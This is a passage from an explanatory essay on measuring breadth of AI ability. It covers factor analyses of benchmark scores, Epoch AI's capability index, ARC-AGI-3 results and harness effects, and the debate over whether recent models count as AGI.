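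The most recent of these analyses, *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026), uses scores from 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but only 19 had results on all five main tests.

| | Models | Tests | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 82% by three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 66% by a general factor |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | nearly 80% by the first component |
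| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% by the first component |

These patterns are much stronger than the one in animals, where two tasks correlate at about 0.185 on average. But the tests given to models are also more alike. Krakauer's five cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science, all as written questions. Ilić and Gignac had no tests of spatial ability, and they say this may have inflated their general factor.

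The general component shrinks when the tests are more varied. *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, used tests that included understanding videos, operating a computer and playing a factory-building game. The first component explained about half the variation in scores, though this figure is rough too, because Epoch AI had to estimate many missing scores from those of similar models. Dhar and colleagues found that models' rankings on Chollet's abstraction puzzles differed considerably from their rankings on LMArena, where people vote for the answers they prefer.

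### One number for each model

Epoch AI uses the overlap between benchmarks to give each model a single score, the *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), even though most models have not been tested on most benchmarks. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), which sets out the method, uses 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, just under a fifth of the possible combinations.

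They assume that a model's score depends on how far its capability, C, exceeds the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The slope, α, sets how sharply scores rise as models improve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%.

Here is how two models can be compared without having taken the same tests. To keep it simple, let every slope be 1.

1. We choose one benchmark, X, and set its difficulty at 0.
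2. Model A scores 73% on X, so its capability is 1.
3. Model A scores 50% on benchmark Y, so Y's difficulty is also 1.
4. Model B has taken only Y and scores 73% on it. It must be 1 above Y's difficulty, so its capability is 2.
5. The formula now predicts that B would score 88% on X, which it has never taken.

With real data, the answers from these steps would depend slightly on where we began. Ho and colleagues therefore start every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then have a computer adjust them all together until the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores are as small as possible. They also add a small penalty for extreme values. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

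The formula fits well, explaining 81% of the variation in scores on average on benchmarks with more than 40 results. The researchers fitted it to these same scores, as Deaner and colleagues did with their ranking of primates, so the fit looks better than it would on new scores. Still, one number per model wouldn't come this close if models' strengths were unrelated. Some models did depart from the formula's predictions. Claude models did better than predicted at fixing software and worse on a test that uses images, while Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on the image test.

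A good fit doesn't show that equal steps on the index are equal gains in ability. Epoch AI says that a ten-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but that a score means nothing by itself. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* objects that the modelling assumptions determine the size of the intervals, as they do with IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 isn't really the same increment as the step from 115 to 130. The scale also has no human score. GPT-5's score of 150 is a convention, so we can't tell from it whether GPT-5 is above or below human level.

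### A gap that every model shares

Good fits and high correlations can both hide a weakness that all the models have. Here are five imaginary models and a typical person:

| | Writing | Arithmetic | Spatial puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 50 | 45 | 10 |
| Model 2 | 60 | 60 | 20 |
| Model 3 | 70 | 65 | 30 |
| Model 4 | 80 | 80 | 40 |
| Model 5 | 90 | 95 | 50 |
| Typical person | 70 | 70 | 70 |

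Every model scores exactly 40 points lower on spatial puzzles than on writing. Yet across the five models, writing and puzzles correlate perfectly, writing and arithmetic correlate at 0.99, and the first component explains more than 99% of the variation. As with g in mice, the analysis leaves out whatever all the models share. The best model scores far above the person in two abilities but below them in the third.

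The ECI method would fit these scores easily by rating spatial puzzles as harder than the other two tests. That rating is correct for these models, but the person finds puzzles no harder than writing. Adding the person to the data would worsen the fit, because no single ability score can predict 70 on both tests if one is rated much harder. So a scale that describes AI models well may describe people badly.

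If none of the models could solve any of the puzzles, the gap would disappear from the analysis, as tasks do when every animal gets the same score. Krakauer notes that a benchmark also becomes useless for this kind of analysis once the leading models all score close to full marks.

One remedy is to rate each question beforehand for how much knowledge, memory or spatial reasoning it demands, and then find the level of demand at which each model begins to fail. A weakness shared by all the models would then show up as a low level on that scale, whichever models were in the sample. The ratings would still have to be fair to minds that find different things hard.

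### General intelligence as correlation

According to Ilić and Gignac, many computer scientists use "artificial general intelligence" to mean human-level intelligence. Gignac and Szodorai (2024) proposed that the term should instead mean that AI systems' abilities correlate positively, because in people such correlations, known as the positive manifold, appear at all levels of ability, not just among high scorers.

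If we accept this definition, general intelligence doesn't have to come with human-level performance. The 591 models averaged only 18% on school arithmetic word problems and 33% on a multiple-choice test of elementary mathematics with four options, where guessing would give 25%. Yet their scores on different tests were more strongly positively correlated than people's are.

Defining general ability by positive correlations between abilities makes the answer no by definition, just as including human-level performance in the definition would make it yes. Correlations also describe a group, so we couldn't say whether a new model is general until we had chosen other models to compare it with. And if we tested a hundred pocket calculators of varying quality, their scores on addition, multiplication and division would correlate positively, even though no calculator has a broad range of abilities.

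Gignac and Szodorai partly guard against this by expecting true general intelligence to show up in both verbal and spatial tests. But someone still has to decide how varied the tests must be, which is a question of breadth rather than correlation. Gignac and Szodorai also suspect that language models show "artificial achievement" rather than intelligence, because a test of intelligence needs problems that are new to the test taker, and we rarely know what a model saw in training. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether models show achievement or intelligence, so they call their factor "artificial general ability".

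### Why would the scores rise together?

Release dates can make AI models' scores correlate, much as age can make pigeons' scores correlate. Later models are better at nearly everything, so almost any test will rank a model from 2019 below one from 2025. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.73 between the rankings of models on different benchmarks, and 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. It warns that correlations tend to be higher for benchmarks that cover a wide range of release dates.

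Krakauer tried to remove this effect by subtracting from each score the score expected for a model released on that date. The first component's share fell from 90% to 77%, and all ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71. Progress over time therefore explains some, but not most, of the pattern.

He also compared models released close together. The first component explained 92% of the variation among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77% among seven from the following six months. Average scores rose from 59% to 80% between the two groups. If this is right, abilities became somewhat less correlated as the level rose, which we wouldn't expect if breadth and level were closely linked. But each group had only seven models, and correlations can also weaken when scores are close to the ceiling.

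Krakauer goes further and argues that abilities trade off underneath the general factor, but his method produces negative correlations whether or not they do. After he removed the factor, seven of the ten correlations were negative, and the average of all ten was −0.24. He concludes that knowledge trades off against programming, and school arithmetic against competition mathematics. However, all five tests count about equally towards the general factor, so removing it is close to subtracting each model's own average. In the same way, a student with 95 in mathematics and 85 in history is below their own average of 90 in history, although 85 is a good mark. After the subtraction, each model's remaining scores must add up to about zero. If the five tests vary about equally, the average correlation must then be about −0.25.

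Near-duplicate models can also inflate the correlations between tests. Developers often make new models by adjusting existing ones, so a sample of 600 could be 300 versions of one strong model and 300 of one weak one. All the tests would correlate strongly, but we would have only two distinct cases. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models and removed 85% of them as too similar to others, judging mainly by their names and sizes. The results hardly changed when they made this filter looser or stricter, which is reassuring, but models with different names can still share much of their training data.

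Model size is the most likely common cause. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) argues that the dominant factor in such studies is largely a proxy for size. In his alternative statistical model, size influences several separate capabilities, which in turn influence the scores. This model fit better than the usual factor models, even after accounting for its complexity, and the dominant factor disappeared. Ruan and colleagues also found that within a family of models built the same way, the main component rises very regularly with training computation.

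Size can't be the whole explanation, though. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) correlated with general ability at 0.54, which accounts for less than a third of the variation in ability. The amount and quality of training data presumably matter too, but Ilić and Gignac didn't have that information for enough models.

Size is a confound because it could improve many separate abilities at once, much as harmful mutations might explain g in mice by impairing many separate abilities. A bigger model could instead be better at everything because it has more of some general ability. Overlapping processes, or abilities that help one another develop, could produce the same correlations.

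### Deep or contingent?

Epoch AI describes two worlds in which benchmark scores would look much the same. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so developers can only improve a model by raising that ability, which makes it better at everything. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate and each needs its own work, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all.

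The choice of benchmarks makes the two even harder to tell apart. Epoch AI looks for tests that are economically valuable and widely used, and developers have strong reasons to improve on these. If a skill improves only with special effort and nobody makes that effort, the tests probably won't include it.

Some evidence supports the deep world. Language models that had only learned to predict fairly unfiltered web text overtook specialised programs on many language tasks. Ruan and colleagues also predicted how well GPT-4 would do on tasks that require acting over many steps, using only scores on simpler tests and data from much weaker models. This suggests the simpler tests measure something that carries over to more complicated work, although programming ability accounted for much of the prediction.

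The evidence for the contingent world mostly concerns limits on how far abilities rise together. Epoch AI's data had a second, much smaller component of borderline significance. Models that scored high on it were good at carrying out tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and advanced mathematics. A colleague of the author recognised Claude in this pattern, which explains the "Claudiness" in the title. Anthropic had concentrated on coding, and that didn't automatically make Claude excellent at mathematics. Developers also spend heavily on training data for particular industries, which would be strange if only one general ability mattered.

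A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had trained for. If models' scores on it closely followed the general component, that would be evidence for the deep world. Epoch AI points out that such a test is hard to arrange, because outsiders don't know what the models were trained on.

A broad but subhuman mind could exist in both worlds. In the deep world, it would be a model with only a little of the general ability, and so a modest performer at everything. In the contingent world, it would be a model whose developers had done only a little work on each skill. The correlations suggest that developers who improve a language model in one respect usually end up with one that is better in most others. They would therefore build weaker broad minds before stronger ones, unless a model needs to reach some minimum strength before it can be broad at all. As with the people who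 solved mazes, comparing the models with one another can't reveal such a minimum if they are all on the same side of it.

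## Do the broadest AI systems perform at human level overall?

Comparing AI systems with people, instead of with one another, may reveal more about any minimum strength that breadth requires. If a system handled a very wide range of problems but did worse than people at nearly all of them, any such minimum would have to be below human level.

### Fifty-seven video games

An early large test of breadth used games for the Atari 2600, a home console from 1977. A program receives the screen and the score, picks joystick moves, and has to learn each game by playing it. Researchers settled on a standard set of 57 games and a scale on which random play scores 0% and a human benchmark scores 100%. For most of the games, the benchmark came from a professional games tester with about two hours' practice.

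DeepMind's MuZero (2019) averaged about 5,000% on this scale, or fifty times the human benchmark, but it fell short of the benchmark on six games, which is not apparent from the mean. It scored nothing in one of them, Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to make a long series of correct moves before earning any points.

DeepMind's Agent57 (2020) was the first program to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games, although its average score was slightly lower than MuZero's. It could play in many styles, from pure exploration to pure pursuit of points, and learned which one suited each game. On these games, it was above human level under any sensible rule for combining the scores, including taking the lowest one.

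But Agent57 trained a separate network for each game, and the network that plays Pong is useless at Skiing. Like the agent that needed half a million moves to learn tic-tac-toe, Agent57 ended up skilled but learned extremely slowly. It took 78 billion frames to learn Skiing, which is about 41 years of continuous play.

### Gato, one network for 604 tasks

DeepMind's Gato is a single network that learned 604 tasks, and it could chat, caption photographs, play Atari games and stack real blocks with a robot arm. Its developers turned words, images, button presses and the arm's movements into one kind of numbered symbol, and trained the network to predict the next symbol. Many of the training examples were recordings of specialised programs at work, so Gato learned largely by imitating them.

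Gato reached at least half of the expert's score on more than 450 of its tasks. It matched the average human score on 23 Atari games, but its conversation was often superficial or wrong. Gato was broad, if doing many kinds of task is enough for breadth, but it performed below human level overall.

To test whether Gato could learn new tasks, its developers held four back from its training. Gato could take in only 1,024 symbols at a time, too few to learn much from examples in its input, so they trained it further on demonstrations of each task. Its earlier training generally helped with three of them, but on the fourth, the Atari game Boxing, a network without that training did better. Gato's skills therefore carried over to some tasks that resembled its old ones, but nothing suggests that it could have learned most of what a person can. This makes it a doubtful example of a broad but subhuman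 mind.

### Ten abilities, scored separately

Language models are better candidates, because people can give them a new task just by describing it. The most detailed comparison of two of these models with people comes from the ten-ability test that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed. They took the abilities from Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, a classification that psychologists developed from over a century of test results.

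Each ability's ten points are divided among narrower abilities. Working memory, for example, has two points for text, two for sound, four for images and video, and two for combining them. To test long-term storage, a grader might ask the system to summarise the ending of a story it saw the day before. A system gets no extra points for exceeding the standard of a well-educated adult.

| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
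|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing and speech | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27** | **57** |

GPT-4's total of 27 came from uneven scores, including zero on four abilities and eight on another. So it doesn't do everything about a quarter as well as a person, and it is unlike agent A, which solved all the easy problems and none of the hard ones. Two of the zeros arose because the version that the researchers graded could neither see nor hear. A blind and deaf person would lose those twenty points too, along with most of the points for working memory, but could still have a very broad mind. The zero for reasoning about new problems is stronger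 evidence against GPT-4's breadth, because breadth depends on handling unfamiliar problems.

GPT-5 did much better there, but still stored no new memories. In mid-2025, the essay on If Anyone Builds It guessed that GPT-5 was less general at reasoning than a human child. It suggested that GPT-5 had memorised far more shallow patterns, while a child probably solves comparable problems by thinking more deeply. The ten scores don't test this guess about how the model works.

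Engineers can work around some of these weaknesses. They can put a whole project's documents into the model's working memory to compensate for its lack of long-term storage, or let it search the web for facts it would otherwise get wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions" and warn that they create a brittle illusion of generality. People also rely on notebooks and libraries, so outside help doesn't always mean an ability is an illusion. But their objection to the first workaround is a good one, because rereading everything takes a lot of computation and fails for tasks that depend on weeks of accumulated experience.

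### Games without instructions

The third version of Chollet's Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, ARC-AGI-3, tests the ability to learn something new. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 135 small games, each on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players have at most seven kinds of action, such as pressing a key or clicking a cell. Nobody tells them the rules or the goal, so they have to find out what their actions do and what counts as winning, then plan how to win. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, so book learning is of little use.

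The score for each level depends on how many actions the player needs:

score = (actions a person needed ÷ actions the model needed)²

A model that takes 20 actions where a person took 10 scores 25%, and one that takes 50 scores 4%. Later levels count more than early ones.

When the foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, it means people collectively, not each person. Ten people tried each game, and the designers kept it if at least two finished every level. The "person" in the formula is roughly the median of those who completed the level, so people who got stuck don't lower the standard. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that on the previous version, ARC-AGI-2, the average test-taker scored 60%, even though panels of people solved every task. A typical person would therefore probably score below 100% on ARC-AGI-3.

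Even so, the models were far below any reasonable human standard in March 2026, when the best of them scored 0.50%. Testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes is worth at least about 4%. A total of 0.50% means that it failed at least seven-eighths of the levels, counting later ones for more. The scores then rose very quickly:

| Model | Released or tested | Score |
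|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March 2026 | 0.50% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | by July 2026 | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 30.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% |

Alberto notes in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that GPT-5.6 Sol's predecessor had scored 0.43% only three months earlier. The squaring in the formula exaggerates such jumps. A model that completes every level but takes four times as many actions as a person scores about 6%. If it halves its actions, it scores 25%, and if it halves them again, 100%. But the early models mostly failed to finish levels, so their successors must have learned to solve games as well as to play them more efficiently.

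### A player who forgets their own thoughts

Astra has a second score of 99.9% on the same games. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* attributes the difference to the *harness*, the software that passes each position to the model and controls what it can remember between moves. In the Standard harness, Astra can carry forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves Astra's earlier reasoning and condenses the record when it grows too long.

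In July, OpenAI said it was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score and blamed the official settings (*How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark*, 2026). The model scored 38.3% with OpenAI's own settings, compared with the official 7.8%. That is nearly five times as high, but OpenAI describes the gain as a tripling, so the two figures may not cover the same games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet replied that settings made for the benchmark are not allowed, but that general settings available to every customer are fair.

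The software used for Astra's 99.9% score let the model keep its own earlier reasoning, as every human player does. It didn't work out the rules of any game, though Constantin (2026) credits it with the score in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*. With the Standard harness, Astra is more like a person who forgets their thoughts after every move and has only a notebook. The Standard score is useful for comparing models under equal conditions, but the 99.9% seems fairer for comparing Astra with people.

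Astra looks superhuman at these games when its reasoning is preserved. ARC Prize found that it used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels, and Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports an average reduction of 51.7%. Astra translated each game's mechanics into logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them.

### Mathematics on the same dates

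Most people can learn an ARC-AGI-3 game in a few minutes, but hardly anyone can do research mathematics. The models showed the opposite pattern. OpenAI says that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a longstanding open problem. Its official score on the games at the time was 7.8%.

By September the contrast had almost disappeared. Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems, according to ASCII.jp's *OpenAI「GPT-6 Astra」驚異の進化 “未知に挑む力”人間超える*. Its score on the games was either somewhat lower or slightly higher than that, depending on the harness. It scored only 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests software development and similar work, but its rivals scored lower. Percentages from different tests don't share a scale, so we can't conclude that Astra is worse at software than at mathematics.

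### Is AI already general at human level?

In early 2026, before any of the ARC-AGI-3 results, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist argued in *Nature* that AI had already achieved general intelligence. According to Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks start from a common definition, a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. They see no sharp threshold between clear examples of general intelligence, such as humans, and things that clearly lack it, such as pocket calculators. They argue that we judge other people's intelligence by what they say and do, and that we credit people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence than current models provide.

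Critics reply that the models lack several things that people have. On most of these, the two sides accept the same facts.

Physical action is the clearest case. Nobody thinks a language model can grease a car or fold laundry by itself. The essay replies that Stephen Hawking's paralysis did not reduce his intelligence, so moving and thinking are separable. Daniel Story, commenting at Daily Nous, finds this inconsistent, because the definition was about what humans can do, and controlling one's movements is something human minds do. According to Melanie Mitchell in Scientific American, common definitions of AGI lost their connection with the physical world when it became clear that machines would keep struggling to handle objects. Hendrycks and colleagues also leave out motor skills. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) offers a sensible compromise, averaging the cognitive abilities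 and scoring the sensory and motor ones separately. We can then say that a system is at human level in one respect but not the other.

*Lasting learning* is harder to set aside. According to the essay, slow learning needn't mean less intelligence, since a chess master who took ten years to reach that standard plays as well as one who took a year. That is true of their chess, but breadth includes what a mind could go on to learn, and someone who needed ten years for every skill would never acquire many. A model that retains nothing after training is even worse off, unless its notes can stand in for memory. How much this matters depends mainly on how heavily lasting learning is weighted. Storing new memories counts for a tenth of the total in the ten-ability test, but a critic could reasonably give it half.

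People also disagree about reliability, and part of that disagreement is factual. Chen and colleagues say that models invent facts less often than they used to, and that humans have false memories too. One commenter answers that a philosophy professor can usually tell you which subjects they know less well, whereas a model's errors are unpredictable. Researchers could settle this by asking models and professors how confident they are in each answer and comparing that confidence with how often they were right.

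On *agency*, the essay grants that language models don't form independent goals or act unprompted, but compares them to an oracle that answers only when consulted. Will Conner objects that general intelligence plausibly requires forming new goals in unfamiliar situations. ARC-AGI-3 tests a small part of this, because players have to work out the goal themselves. Astra could do this, though someone still had to start the game.

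Tim Maudlin makes the more fundamental objection that behaviour alone can't settle the matter. An enormous table that listed a suitable reply to every possible conversation would pass any written test, but nobody would call it intelligent. How a system produces its answers is therefore relevant evidence. If "intelligence" requires the right inner workings, this is a dispute about definitions. Maudlin's point also matters in practice because, as in Chollet's argument about chess, good answers from a machine are weaker evidence of wider ability than the same answers from a person, at least until we know whether the machine had seen something very similar in training.

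The September results didn't settle whether Astra is AGI. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, suggested that people may look back on it as the model with which AGI arrived. Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada* reports that the head of the chipmaker Nvidia announced AGI's arrival three days after the launch, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that Astra might meet one or two of ten criteria he had drawn up with Miles Brundage. None of them disputes the scores. OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, but EconoTimes, in an article on Astra's two scores, notes that the company reported no result for the model on GDPval, its test of professional tasks. So even by OpenAI's own definition, the claim that Astra is AGI needs evidence that a set of puzzle games can't provide.

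### Will the weak abilities catch up?

The uneven profile might be a passing stage that more or better training should correct by raising the weak abilities. But if the design causes it, those abilities should stay weak until someone changes the design.

The history of Chollet's benchmark supports the first explanation. Scores on the original version stayed below 20% for five years, until 2024. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports a best score of 3.0% on the second version in May 2025, and Opus 5 reached 90.4% on it fourteen months later. On the third version, scores rose from 0.50% in March to 62.7% less than six months later, so the low March scores did not reflect a permanent limit.

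Memory fits the second explanation better. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero for storing new memories, although GPT-5 gained 30 points overall. A language model's parameters normally stay fixed once training ends, so it has nowhere to put new experience except its limited working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest adding a module that keeps adjusting the parameters as the model is used, which would be a change of design. Astra's results point the same way. With its reasoning effort at the maximum in both harnesses, it scored 62.7% when it could carry forward only its notes, and 98.6% when it kept its earlier reasoning as well. (The 99.9% came from a run at a lower effort.)

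*ARC-AGI-3* argues more specifically that models can master any subject that their training covered well, provided a computer can check the answers exactly. Mathematics and programming meet both conditions. So does a game with a definite win, once developers have enough similar games to train on. A computer can't exactly check how well someone teaches a shy child to read, or whether closing a failing school is the right decision. On this account, the weak abilities that can't be checked automatically will be the last to improve.

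A model that reached human level at its weakest ability could still have an uneven profile, like the imaginary machine that became five times as good at everything. Goertzel expects such a model to be far above human level at other abilities.

### What the fast gains leave open

When the games came out, Chollet said that any rapid improvement in scores would represent real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. After Astra's result, ARC Prize said that a near-perfect score did not prove that AGI had been achieved, because the games are closed and deterministic, unlike the world. The two statements are compatible, but it matters whether developers made their models better at learning in general or only at learning this type of game.

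Some evidence supports the narrower possibility. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 was public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private collection of interactive puzzles, than it had on ARC-AGI-3. On a puzzle with common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move. On a game that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Ning says this pattern fits training on games of the same genre, though his test can't show what Anthropic trained the model on.

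The foundation suspects that something similar happened with its earlier puzzles. While solving one, Google's Gemini 3 used the code that links numbers to colours in those puzzles, although nobody had mentioned the code or named the benchmark. Some training on similar puzzles wouldn't make the gains worthless, since people also improve at puzzles with practice. But a person learned these games without such training, and a model that needs thousands of similar ones first has shown less breadth.

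A new benchmark on which models score close to zero wouldn't prove much either. Its designers look for tasks that are easy for people and hard for machines, so they are aiming for low first scores. Those scores show that such tasks still exist, but we can't infer from them how much of human ability the tasks make up. We would learn more from tasks chosen without knowing how models did on them, such as a random sample of what people learn at work and at home.

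A benchmark could show that a model's breadth matches a human's only if it came from outside any genre that developers had trained for and its format stayed secret until the model was finished. Researchers would also have to report how ordinary people did, including those who failed. If models scored at human level on their first attempt at several unrelated tests of this kind, training on the genre would no longer be a good explanation for the scores. If one ability stayed low through several generations of models despite developers' hard work to raise it, that would be strong evidence of a limit in the design.

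The tests would also have to last longer. People usually finish an ARC-AGI-3 game within about twenty minutes, so even a perfect score is little evidence of learning that builds up over months. Researchers could give a model and a new employee the same unfamiliar job, such as keeping the books of a small shipping firm, and compare how much each had improved after twelve weeks.
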